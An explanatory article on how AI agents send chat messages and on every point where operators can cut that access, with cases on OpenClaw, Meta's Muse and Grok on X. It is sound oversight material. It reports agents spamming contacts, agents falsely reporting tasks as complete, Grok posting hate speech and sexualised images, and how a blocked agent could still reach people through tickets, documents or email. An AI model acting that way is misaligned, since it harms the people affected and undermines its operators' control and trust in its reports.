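# Cutting off a language model's access to a chat system, and what the model can still do

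## How does a language model send a message on a chat platform?

A language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text. An AI agent combines a language model with software that runs the model in a loop and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Companies connect agents to chat platforms such as Slack and Discord so that the agents can, for example, answer questions in a channel or tell someone that a job has finished. If the people responsible for an agent want it to stop posting, they can tell it to stop, take away the tool it posts with, cancel the key that lets it into the platform, or have the platform block its account. What each of these does depends on how a message gets from the model to the platform.

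People may want an agent off a messaging service simply because it sends spam. At the end of January 2026 Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began trying OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that clears inboxes, books restaurants and checks people in for flights. He had it email him a news digest at 5:30 every morning, then gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), the assistant sent Boyd and his wife over 500 messages. It also sent unwanted messages to other people in his contacts, apparently at random.

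That figure rests on Boyd's own account, and nobody quoted in the story explains what triggered the messages. The longer version, The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), adds that Boyd later patched OpenClaw's code himself. Peter Steinberger, who created the software, replied that it was "simply not done yet" and blamed the main security breaches on users who don't read its guidelines. The Star also quotes Kasimir Schulz of the security company HiddenLayer, who worries that OpenClaw can read private data, take in content from untrusted sources, and communicate with the outside world. His worry applies even to an agent that has never misbehaved. An attacker who tricks an agent into collecting private data has no way to get the data out if the agent really has lost the ability to communicate externally.

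### From text to a posted message

A language model can't post anything by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." Software called a harness shows the model which tools are available, executes the model's requests and returns the results. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* also distinguishes a standard model, which only generates text, from the harness, which turns that text into action. So when people talk about what "the agent" did, they mean the model and the harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise says that evaluating an agent means evaluating both.

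An office agent, invented for this example, processes a company's invoices and tells a colleague in accounts when a batch is ready. It has just finished the March batch.

Before the model generates a word, the harness assembles the text that the model will read. This includes the instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools, which are functions the harness offers the model. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description of its purpose, and the inputs it takes. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that these definitions go into the system message, the standing instructions that accompany every request, where they take up room like any other text. The model doesn't receive the tools' code. If the tools belong to an outside service, the harness may first have to fetch the list. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to such services, defines one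 request for listing tools and another for calling them.

The model then writes a tool call, which is structured text requesting that the harness run a particular tool. In plain notation it might look like this:

```
call:     17
tool:     send_message
channel:  accounts
text:     The March invoices are ready for review.
```

Real formats have more punctuation but contain much the same information. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a format in which a call consists of an identifier, the tool's name and its inputs, and the response as a whole includes a note that the model stopped in order to use a tool. At this point, the message has not reached anyone in accounts.

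Next, the harness reads the call and checks that it names an existing tool and includes the required inputs. OpenAI's sample code raises an error if the name is unknown. A developer can also make the harness wait for a person to approve the call. Slack's sample app for agents sets approval to "never", so calls proceed without waiting for approval.

To send a message to Slack, the harness has to attach a credential, which is a key or token that proves to a platform that a request comes from an authorised account. On Slack, the token travels in the header of the web request, separate from the message. The developer's code puts it there, so the model doesn't need to read or write it. Some systems keep credentials even further from the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that originally held credentials in the same container as the code that the model generated.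 The engineers moved the tokens for outside tools into a vault that this code cannot reach. A separate program now fetches the right token and contacts the outside service, so even the harness never handles the token.

Slack checks the token and its permissions, which are called scopes. Sending a message through Slack's official tools for agents requires the "chat:write" scope. If the token has that scope, the message appears in the channel. The token also determines whose name appears on the message. The sample app uses the token of the person who installed it, so colleagues see a message from that person.

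Last, the harness writes the result into the conversation, with the identifier of the call it answers, and runs the model again:

```
result for call:  17
status:           posted
```

If something had gone wrong, the result would have contained an error message, and the model would have generated its next output with that message in its input. An error therefore doesn't end the run by itself. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a call is invalid or lacks an input, Claude will retry two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. The loop continues until the model produces a response with no tool call, or the harness stops it for another reason, such as a length limit.

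Lee and Lee (2026) call the line between the model's decision and the actual event the "execution boundary". In *Subjects, Not Authors*, a study of how organisations can govern agents that handle shared data, they argue that enforcement is possible only there. The path just described supports their claim, at least for hard limits. Every check on the invoice message happens after the model has written its text, in software that can refuse the request whatever the text says. An operator can cut the connection at several of these points.

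Because of the same gap, a model can write "I've told the accounts team" when no message exists. For this reason, Anthropic separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the test is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which agents had real accounts and tools. In several cases, an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted the report. Someone who wants to know whether an agent has stopped posting should check the platform's records before relying on what the agent says.

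### Four ways to reach one colleague

An output channel is any means by which something the agent produces reaches a person, another agent or an outside system. Chat messages are one such channel, and even a single platform has several. Slack's tools for agents can send a message now or schedule it for later, add an emoji reaction, edit a shared document (which Slack calls a canvas), upload a file or update a list. Sending and scheduling messages both require the "chat:write" scope, while reactions, canvases, files and lists each have their own scopes. If an administrator withdraws "chat:write" from an agent's token, the agent can no longer use that token to send messages, but it keeps any permission it had to edit canvases.

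The office agent can reach its colleague in accounts in four ways. It can use the chat tool. It can comment on work tickets, because each batch of invoices has a ticket that the agent updates and the colleague follows. It can write in the shared document where it lists the invoices, which the colleague opens most mornings. And it can open the company's email in the web browser it needs for looking up suppliers. Only the chat tool is explicitly meant for messaging, so someone checking the agent's list of tools for ways to send messages could easily miss the browser.

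This set-up is realistic. Shapira and colleagues built their agents on OpenClaw, the same software Boyd used, and gave them Discord, individual email accounts, file storage and unrestricted use of a command line. Harness developers also have a reason to include general-purpose tools. Anthropic publishes ready-made definitions for a browser and a command line and has trained Claude on them, so the model uses them more reliably than custom equivalents. One can calculate how much losing the chat tool reduces the office agent's chance of getting a message through after accounting for the other three ways to send it.

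### Skill, access and propensity

Three things affect whether a language model sends a chat message, and each can change independently of the others. They are the model's skill at writing a clear message and a valid tool call, its access to a working channel, and its propensity to use that channel, meaning how likely it is to send a message when it could. The colleague in accounts hears about the invoices only if the office agent has enough of all three. People often call the removal of a chat tool a "capability restriction", but that phrase doesn't distinguish between skill, access and propensity.

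Skill sits in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and access lies outside them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, has a compact way of writing this. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats any result as the product of a configured system

$$S = (M, H, E, U)$$

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which the agent operates, and U the user or institution that delegates authority to it. Deleting the chat tool changes H. If Slack blocks the account, E changes. M is the same in both cases, and the survey observes that changing the commands available to a model can alter outcomes without any change to its weights. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes a similar separation using the word "affordances", by which it means "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world". On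 its account a system's capabilities have some absolute limit, and how near the system comes to that limit in a given setting depends partly on its affordances.

If the office agent is asked to inform accounts after every channel has been removed, it will fail each time. A tester who saw only the score might conclude that the model had become bad at messaging, but restoring the chat tool would bring the score back up without any retraining.

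Propensity is harder to see from the outside. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour and reports that predictions of performance improve when they include propensities alongside capabilities. Shapira and colleagues studied agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 in OpenClaw, which wakes an agent every half hour to check for anything that needs attention and lets it schedule its own jobs. An agent could in principle pursue a goal for days unprompted, but these agents hardly ever did. They went back to their owners for detailed instructions, in one case even after being told to act autonomously. This may be partly because the scheduling features were buggy and often failed to run, but the researchers saw no more initiative without explicit instructions after fixing the set-up. The study ran in early 2026 with a handful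 of agents, and newer models may well behave differently, but it shows that agents can have access to a means of acting and leave it largely unused. The agents also lacked skill in at least one task, needing a lot of human help when the researchers encouraged them to set up their own email accounts.

Removing chat access directly changes only the model's access. The model can still compose the message about the invoices, word for word. Its propensities may shift indirectly, because what a model writes depends on what it reads, and it now reads a shorter list of tools or an error instead of a confirmation. It might drop the matter, tell its user that it couldn't send the message, or put the same sentence in a ticket comment. Experiments are needed to find out which of these is likely. Telling an agent not to post, by contrast, leaves the chat tool in place and acts only on the agent's propensity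 to use it.

In Boyd's case, disconnecting iMessage would have closed the channel that carried the 500 messages. It would not have fixed whatever made the agent send them, and the agent could still have written to his inbox.

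## Where can the connection be cut, and who can cut it?

Boyd had given OpenClaw access to iMessage himself, so he could take it away. In a company, several people control parts of the path between the model and the channel. If the firm with the office agent wants it to stop posting in Slack, the manager who uses the agent can act, and so can the developer who maintains the harness, the administrator of the Slack workspace, Slack itself, and whoever runs the office network.

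Telling the model not to use the chat system, or removing the chat tools from its list, changes only what the model reads. Every other way to cut the connection works at an enforcement point, a place outside the model where software or a person allows or refuses a request.

### An instruction not to post

The manager can type "don't post in Slack" into the conversation, or the developer can add the sentence to the system message. Neither needs Slack's cooperation. The model reads the instruction the next time the harness runs it. If the model still writes a call to the chat tool, the harness attaches the token as usual and Slack posts the message, because neither the harness nor Slack checks the call against the instruction. How often models comply has to be measured by experiment.

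Instructions have one advantage over every other restriction here, because a single instruction, such as "Don't tell accounts anything until I've checked the totals", can cover chat, ticket comments, the shared document and email. No permission setting in Slack can express that rule, since Slack has no information about the totals or the tickets.

It's hard to tell from a conversation whether an instruction is holding an agent back. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, a personal assistant made by Meta, from its online shop. In The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?*, a reporter raised the ban with Muse, which called it unfair and lazy but still refused to shop on the site. Meta might have instructed Muse to stay away from Amazon, or Muse might have stopped after hitting Amazon's block. The refusal would read much the same either way, and only someone with access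 to the harness could find out which happened.

### A shorter list of tools

The developer can also remove the chat tool from the list that the harness shows the model. The model then generates its next output from input that no longer lists a tool for sending Slack messages.

If an outside service provides the tool, that service controls what is on the list. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires the service's server to return the set of tools currently available. This set can be empty, change over time, and depend on the credential sent with the request, so a server can list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. A Slack administrator who withdraws the permission to post may therefore remove the chat tool from the model's list without changing the harness.

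The change may take a few minutes to reach the model. Harnesses keep copies of tool lists to avoid fetching them before every step, and servers can specify how long a copy stays fresh. An example in Model Context Protocol (2026) uses five minutes. If the office agent's harness fetches the list at 9:00 and the service withdraws the chat tool at 9:01, the harness can keep showing the model the tool until 9:05.

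A server can shorten the delay by announcing that its tool list has changed. Model Context Protocol specifies that the harness should then fetch the list again, even if its current copy hasn't expired. The protocol's TypeScript toolkit sends this notice automatically whenever a developer disables or removes a tool. The Python toolkit sets the list's default freshness period to zero, so the list is out of date as soon as it arrives.

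These arrangements depend on the harness. It has to opt in to change notices, according to the announcement of the protocol's July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and the protocol lets it decide whether to honour the freshness times. In *MCP*, a thread on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, users complain that a notice has no effect in the middle of a session, giving examples of new tools that never appear. A withdrawn tool would presumably remain for the same reason until someone restarted the session.

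Developers also have a reason not to change the tool list during a run. Model providers store their processing of text they have already handled, which makes repeated requests cheaper. Under the protocol, servers should return tools in a stable order, partly to keep this stored work usable. Deleting a tool changes the text, so the provider may have to process it again. A developer might prefer to leave the tool in the list and refuse calls to it.

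### Refusing the call when it arrives

Suppose an agent announces the March invoices in a chat channel, and an hour later the developer deletes the chat tool. The conversation still contains the earlier call, including the tool's name, the channel and the message's layout, followed by a result that reads "posted". When the April batch is ready, the model may well copy that successful example and write another call, although the tool is no longer on its list.

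Whether the colleague in accounts receives the second message depends on the harness, the software that handles the model's tool calls. If the harness passes the call to a server that no longer has the tool, the server returns the error "Unknown tool", followed by the tool's name. But if the developer deleted only the description shown to the model and left the function connected, the harness can still run the call and post the message in the channel. Hiding a tool makes the model less likely to call it, but stopping a call that the model writes anyway requires a check outside the model.

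The protocol's designers apply the same reasoning to the identifiers that some tools issue, such as a shopping basket number. They advise that "a handle is a name, not a capability", and that the server should check the caller's authorisation each time someone presents one. A tool's name should be treated the same way. It may remain in an old transcript, and knowing it shouldn't be enough to run the tool.

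When a call is refused, the harness must also decide what to tell the model. The protocol distinguishes errors in the request itself, such as an unknown tool, from errors that occur while a tool is running, such as a date in the past. Harnesses should pass the second kind to the model so that it can correct its call. They may also pass on the first kind, though models are less likely to recover from those, according to the specification. An agent that sees the error can report it, but its input now also shows that chat is closed while the ticket system and the shared document are still open.

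Developers can write the rule as a blocklist, which refuses only the actions on it, or as an allowlist, which refuses everything except the actions on it. If the company blocks the chat tool by name and the service later adds a second tool that can post, the second tool will work until somebody notices it. Under an allowlist that covers only reading invoices, updating tickets and looking up suppliers, the new tool fails until somebody adds it to the list.

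The allowlist is the safer default, but it takes more work because the developer has to know in advance everything the agent needs. It also permits whatever the listed tools can do. For example, an agent that can update a ticket can also comment on it, so it can still send messages to the colleague in accounts, who reads the comments.

A company can also put the check outside the harness, in a gateway, a program that relays its agents' requests to outside services. Since July 2026 the Model Context Protocol has required each web request to carry the tool's name in a header, a short field sent before the content. The gateway can therefore refuse every call to the chat tool without reading the messages.

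Servers can also have individual inputs copied into headers. If the Slack server did this with the channel name, the gateway could allow posts in one channel and refuse them in another. The specification warns developers not to copy passwords or personal data this way, because programs along the route can read the headers. In a firm with dozens of agents, a gateway lets one administrator apply a rule to all of them from the next call, without waiting for each developer to change a harness.

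### Approval by a person

The harness can also hold each call until a person accepts or rejects it. The Model Context Protocol recommends that someone always be able to deny a tool call, and that the harness show the inputs first so the user can catch private data before it is sent. Neither is required, so Slack's sample app can turn approval off and still follow the protocol.

Some services themselves ask the user for confirmation. Under the July 2026 version, a server can respond to a call by requesting more input, and the harness then repeats the call with the user's reply attached.

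Approval works well when there are few decisions. For Reuters' *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), journalists gave Muse $200 to buy presents for five fictional relatives, and Muse asked for their approval before it completed purchases. Five presents over several days are easy to review. An agent that posts in a busy channel might ask for approval a hundred times a day, and the reviewer may read the later messages less closely.

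Meta hands some of this work to software. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports Meta's claim that Muse asks users before taking sensitive actions, and that a monitoring agent called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends online. Sentinel doesn't tire as a human reviewer would, but it can still approve something it shouldn't.

Requiring approval stops only the messages that the reviewer rejects, unlike a ban on posting. The tool, the token and the account still work, and the agent goes back to posting unattended as soon as someone turns the approval setting off.

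### Narrowing or revoking the credential

A restriction on the credential applies to any software that uses that credential, even if the developer forgot to disconnect a function or the harness is working from an old list.

Slack lets administrators separate reading from posting. Slack's *legacy oauth scopes* advises developers to replace older, broader permissions with narrower ones, such as "channels:history" for reading messages in public channels. With that scope but without "chat:write", the office agent could read the accounts channel but not reply there. This suits an agent that needs to know what its colleagues are asking for but whose replies they find annoying.

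Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server should return a 403 ("forbidden") error when a harness's token is too narrow for its request, and should name the missing scope. If the token is invalid or expired, the server must return a 401 instead. The same document says that after a 403, a harness acting for a user should normally request a new token with wider scopes, which can mean asking the user to agree. A harness acting on its own behalf may request one or give up.

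This makes sense when an app needs one more permission to finish a job, but it causes a problem when an administrator has removed that permission on purpose. The manager may see a request to let the agent post, assume that something has broken, and click "allow". Someone who removes permissions from a token also needs to decide who can restore them.

Revoking the token is more thorough. Slack's *auth.revoke method* describes a single web request that cancels a token. The request requires no scope, so a program needs only the token itself to make it. An optional test setting leaves the token active, so an operator in a hurry should check the field in the reply that shows whether Slack cancelled the token.

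Revoking a bot's token also deactivates the bot and removes it from its channels. The app stays installed, however, and Slack notes that a developer can get a new token by going through the authorisation process again. Revocation therefore lasts only until someone with the right to reauthorise the app does so.

Both changes take effect quickly. Under the Model Context Protocol, a harness must send its token with every request and the server must check it, so a cancelled token fails on the next request. Messages the agent has already posted stay in the chat.

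Operators can also cancel tokens in bulk. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, offers administrators a command that revokes every Slack token in a workspace, for all users, and deletes the stored copies. LangChain's *Revoke All Slack Tokens For Workspace* labels this a destructive operation that "disconnects Slack entirely". In an emergency, an administrator can use the command without working out which token the misbehaving agent is using, but it would also cut off Slack access for every well-behaved agent that depends on those tokens. It wouldn't affect the office agent's access to tickets or email, which rely on other credentials.

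### Exclusion by the platform

A platform can shut out an account whether or not the agent's developer agrees. The mildest measures restrict an account without removing it. On Discord, for instance, a server's moderators can give an account a timeout, during which it can read messages but not send them.

Gulf News' *WhatsApp accounts under review* (2026) describes several levels of exclusion from WhatsApp, which Meta owns. A restricted account may be unable to start chats with new contacts or create groups, and the restriction ends automatically after a set period. An account under review loses every feature, typically for up to 24 hours. A banned account stays out unless WhatsApp reverses the ban, and the ban is final if the app offers no button for requesting a review.

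WhatsApp's grounds for a ban include automated or bulk messaging, which many agents do. WhatsApp also locks users out by mistake. A spokesperson admitted that "sometimes we get this wrong" after a wave of reviews on 3 August 2026 locked out users in India and elsewhere.

That autumn, users of Instinct, an invite-only assistant that people text or call to have it book flights or tidy their inboxes, reported WhatsApp bans. NDTV Profit's *What Is Instinct?* (2026) names one of them, Atharva Padhye, who posted on 31 October that WhatsApp had banned him right after he signed up. According to his screenshot, recent activity on the account broke the terms of service and he couldn't request a review.

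The Indian Express (2026) reports that several other users described bans. The evidence that Instinct caused them is weak. It consists of social media posts, and the notice Padhye shared doesn't mention the assistant, at least in the passages NDTV Profit quotes.

For part of the morning of 2 November, a separate fault stopped Instinct from replying to anyone on WhatsApp, and users couldn't have told whether a fault or a ban was the cause. Instinct's founder, Noah Shinn, blamed a configuration error at his own company that had interrupted payments to a supplier, and said that the service was working again. His explanation covers a few hours, whereas NDTV Profit mentions complaints about missing replies over several days.

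If WhatsApp did ban people for using Instinct, it blocked the wrong accounts. Instinct has its own phone number, so banning Padhye's account cut off his messages to friends and family but didn't block the assistant's number. He could still reach Instinct by text message or phone call.

Meta can exclude rival assistants more directly, because it controls the interface through which businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp. Earlier in 2026 it barred rival assistants from that interface but not its own, and in March it let the rivals back in for a fee. According to The Indian Express, European Union regulators objected to the fee, ordered Meta to restore access on the earlier terms, and are investigating whether the company abused its market power.

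Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, but let customers keep their accounts. Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September 2026, shops by browsing the site on a customer's behalf, so Amazon had no separate Muse account to close. Amazon first asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from the assistant, which would have left Meta to enforce the restriction. When that didn't work, Amazon itself blocked Muse on 20 September, according to Bishop (2026), *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Customers who tried to shop through Muse saw a warning that access by an unauthorised AI agent breaks Amazon's conditions of use.

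Amazon complained that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details and didn't identify itself while browsing. According to Digital Trends, Meta had already said that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. Reuters reports that Meta declined to comment on Amazon's specific claims. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* explains that Amazon's terms require agents to include a short identifying text in their web requests. The rule matters because a site can't treat agents differently from customers unless it can tell them apart.

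The block was still in force when Reuters ran its shopping test between 9 and 20 November. Muse bought several of the presents from other retailers. On 25 November, Herrera (2026) reported in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* that the two companies were in talks but hadn't reached a deal.

The main disagreements were over search results and advertising, a business worth $68.6 billion to Amazon. An assistant that goes straight to a product skips the adverts. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that month that the company might allow in outside agents that offered a "fair exchange of value". So resolving the security complaint, valid or not, might not be enough to restore Muse's access.

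American courts haven't settled whether a customer's permission entitles an agent to use a site that has refused it. Amazon is in a legal dispute with Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop for its users. Perplexity argues that those users have authorised it to act. In August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, but the case remains open.

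### A block on network traffic

The company's network administrator can block the machine that runs the office agent from connecting to Slack. The connection then fails even if the model writes a correct call and the harness attaches a valid token. The block also stops the agent's browser from opening Slack, which removing the chat tool would not do. It applies to new connections as soon as the administrator turns it on.

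A network block covers only traffic that passes through that network. If the chat tool runs on an outside company's servers, those servers send the message to Slack, so the administrator has to block the connection to them instead. The token also keeps working from any other machine.

Websites can block traffic from their end, sometimes without anyone at the site having considered a particular agent. On 15 September 2026, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, changed its defaults so that new sites admit search engines but block AI agents on pages with advertising, unless the owner chooses otherwise. Engadget also describes unintended blocks. Walmart's checks that visitors are human interrupted Muse, even though Walmart is one of the assistant's retail partners, and the property site Zillow acknowledges that its defences against data harvesting sometimes block agents it permits.

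Companies may disagree about whether there is a block. In the Reuters test, Muse tried three times to buy a $25.99 skincare set from Ulta, another partner, before it bought one from Sephora. Ulta said its automated security had stopped some of Muse's requests, but Meta said it was inaccurate to say Ulta was blocking Muse.

A failed message is weak evidence that a particular restriction works. If the office agent tries to post to Slack and nothing appears, the cause could be the developer's new rule, an expired token, or a network fault. The developer should look for a recorded refusal at the point where the rule is enforced.

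For the office agent's Slack message, the restrictions compare as follows.

| Restriction | Who controls it | What happens if the model writes a call to post | When it takes effect | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to post | User or developer | The message goes out | The next time the model runs | The tool, the token and the account |
| Chat tool left off the list | Developer, or the service that provides the tool | The message can still go out if nothing checks the call | When the harness next refreshes its list | The token, the account and earlier calls in the conversation |
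| Refusal by the harness or a gateway | Developer or gateway administrator | The call fails | At the next call | The token, the account and every permitted tool |
| Human approval | User or operator | The call waits for a decision | At the next call | Everything, including any message the reviewer approves |
| Narrower token | Workspace administrator, along with anyone who can widen it again | Slack refuses to post the message | At the next request | Reading, and any other permission the token keeps |
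| Revoked token | Administrator, or anyone who holds the token | Slack refuses every request made with it | At the next request | The installed app and the agent's other credentials |
| Timeout or ban | The platform or its moderators | The platform refuses the account | When the platform applies it | Other accounts and other services |
| Network block | Network administrator or website owner | The connection fails | At the next connection | The token, the account and traffic from other networks |

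## What happened when Grok's posting functions on X were restricted?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has twice restricted posting by its chatbot Grok on the social network X, first in July 2025 over antisemitic text and again in January 2026 over sexualised images of real people. xAI also owns X, so it could cut Grok's connection at almost any point, whereas Amazon could only block Muse from the outside because Meta runs that assistant.

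Grok answers in public when an X user types "@grok" in a post. Software passes the post to one of xAI's models, and the reply appears under Grok's account. People can also use Grok privately, through a chat window inside X, a separate app or a website.

### July 2025: the text replies stop

On Tuesday 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public replies, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic stereotypes. Some users were goading it, but not every such post was provoked. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the bot appeared to stop giving text answers in public by that afternoon. For a while it still answered requests with images alone, as The Verge's *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise* (2025) describes, and then it stopped posting images too.

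In *Update on where has @grok been* (2025), xAI said it disabled Grok on X at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* puts the shutdown on Tuesday evening, which is consistent with xAI's time, about 6:13 p.m. in New York. xAI didn't mention a stage when Grok posted only images, so 3:13 could be when Grok stopped posting text or when it stopped posting altogether.

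Reporters first suspected a line in Grok's system prompt (also called the system message). xAI had added the line on 6 July to tell Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI publishes the prompt on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the Wall Street Journal found from GitHub's logs that xAI removed the line on Tuesday night.

xAI probably didn't stop Grok's text replies by deleting that line. The Verge reported that Grok was replying only with images while the line was still in the published prompt, although The Decoder reported that the line was deleted first. If The Verge is right, and the published prompt matched the one in use, xAI must have turned off text replies somewhere else. A switch outside the model would also explain why Grok kept posting images after its text replies stopped.

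xAI itself blamed different instructions. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it said, a change to the code behind the X account began adding an old set of instructions to what the model read. Staff experimented with the instructions and traced the trouble to three lines. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The other two told it to reflect the tone and context of a post and to reply "just like a human". When a thread already contained hate speech, these lines led the model to continue in the same vein. The change was active for 16 hours.

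This explanation is specific and fits Musk's remark on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But xAI investigated itself, and its account omits the line it had deliberately added two days earlier, which had a similar meaning. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the prompt changes appeared to have encouraged toxic output from a model trained on unfiltered online data. In both accounts, the trigger was text the model read. xAI had given a similar explanation in May, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, which the company blamed on an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

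On Tuesday night Grok's account announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". That sounds like a filter between the model and the platform, which would be an enforcement point, but xAI didn't specify what it had done. xAI later said it had deleted the old instructions, restructured the system, and tested the result on simulations of the threads that had triggered the problem posts. It also said it had added monitoring and new pre-release checks, and promised to publish the new prompt.

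The suspension lasted a few days. xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July, and by the time Engadget published *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), Grok was back on X, posting that the company had fixed a bug. xAI's statement doesn't give the hour of Grok's return.

xAI said that no other service that relied on a Grok model was affected during this time. Users could still get written answers from the app on the Wednesday. The limited suspension may have suited xAI's purpose, which was to stop a public account from posting hate speech, since the company had traced the fault to code that served that account. The suspension stopped all of the account's replies, while private users kept a service that, according to xAI, didn't have the problem.

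### January 2026: images for subscribers only

The second episode was harder to contain because people wanted the images Grok was producing and could request them in several places. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X gave users a feature for altering real photos. Many used it to show women, and in some cases children, undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly, often under the original picture.

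In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted over 4.4 million images posted by Grok between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They estimated conservatively that 1.8 million of the later images were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, checked a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and estimated a total of about three million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children. Its total is higher partly because it also counted images of men and children.

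On the night of Thursday 8 January, X limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. Everyone else who asked received a message suggesting that they subscribe. For most users this closed the feature, but a good deal stayed open:

- Subscribers, who paid $8 a month, could still tag Grok under a stranger's photo, and the resulting image was visible to everyone, as 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* reported.
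- People who hadn't paid could still have Grok edit images elsewhere on X, according to NewsNation's *Grok still pumps out deepfakes despite new X restriction*.
- The standalone app still generated pictures without a subscription, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted.

The message to non-subscribers said that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers", but it didn't mention the places where they were still free.

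X described the limit as an extra layer of protection for women and children, in a statement quoted by Rediff's *X blocks Grok from creating explicit images after complaints* (2026). The limit may deter some people, because subscribers have card details on file, which should make it easier for the police to identify anyone who breaks the law. xAI had also said that it removes illegal material, permanently suspends accounts and works with the authorities.

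Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, didn't think this would work. He said in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods. Identifying an offender also comes too late for the person in the picture, and the limit didn't restrict the model itself. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk and whose photos users had altered, said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. The British prime minister's spokesperson said that X had turned creating unlawful images into "a premium service".

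Ars Technica's *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block free image editing* also objected that xAI had left Grok's safety guidelines unchanged, including an instruction to assume good intent when someone asked for images of "teenage" girls. Subscribers' requests were therefore subject to the same rules as before.

The critics were right about these gaps, but Conger and colleagues report that the limit "significantly" reduced the number of images on X. Their count came from an analytics company that collects posts on X, so it covers what Grok's account published but not pictures that people made privately in the app or on the website. Some users may have moved there, and the count can't show how many.

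The drop in public posts matters even if some users moved. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who tracked Grok's account for 24 hours, found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" images an hour, while the five other leading deepfake sites averaged 79. Unlike Grok, those sites don't post their images in replies on a large social network. Someone who makes an image in the private app can still post it on X, but has to do so from their own account.

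### The limits of 14 January, and what testers found

Grok's behaviour on X began to change again before X announced anything. Gold (2026), *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry*, reports that researchers at Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, saw Grok respond to image requests less often, even from subscribers. They said it sometimes described a scene in words instead of making a picture, or made a more generic picture. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, also saw fewer bikini images on X, and noted that Grok treated pornographic requests differently in public replies than in private chats on its website.

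On Wednesday 14 January, X announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". The German broadcaster DW reports that these applied to all users, including subscribers, and that X also began to block some image generation based on the user's location. Musk had written the same day that Grok's operating principle was to obey each country's laws. He also said that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. Researchers told Gold that fully nude images were rare and that the main problem, which Musk's denial doesn't address, was Grok putting minors in revealing clothing and sexual poses.

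The new limits worked fairly well on the requests they explicitly covered. Conger and colleagues found that over the following week, Grok's account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but did produce images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Developers have the same problem with a blocklist of tools, which blocks only the tools it lists. X hadn't published how its measures worked, so the testers could only infer the rule from what Grok refused.

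The announcement referred to "the Grok account", and the limits didn't extend to the app or the website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a reporter's tests of these other features on photos of himself. Grok removed his clothes and put him in bikinis in the app, in the chat window inside X and on the website, where he didn't need an account. His tests establish that the private features still offered, for free, the kind of editing that X had said the public account would refuse. We can't tell from them how often Grok complied with requests about women, since he used only photos of himself.

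It is hard to tell how much each set of limits contributed to the fall in public images. The subscription rule came first, and a large drop followed. Within days Grok was also refusing subscribers more often, so some of the later decline probably came from the changes X announced on 14 January or from early versions of them.

Others proposed or imposed broader restrictions. Three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove both the X and Grok apps from their stores, though that would have left the websites running. Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok. Engadget pointed out that xAI could have turned off image generation in every feature until it had fixed the problem, though that would also have meant refusing harmless requests.

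### A setting for individual photos

Later in 2026, users of X's iPhone app noticed a new option in the picture upload menu that let them block Grok from modifying a photo they posted. Neither X nor xAI had announced it. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* (2026) credits the company with making the switch easy to find.

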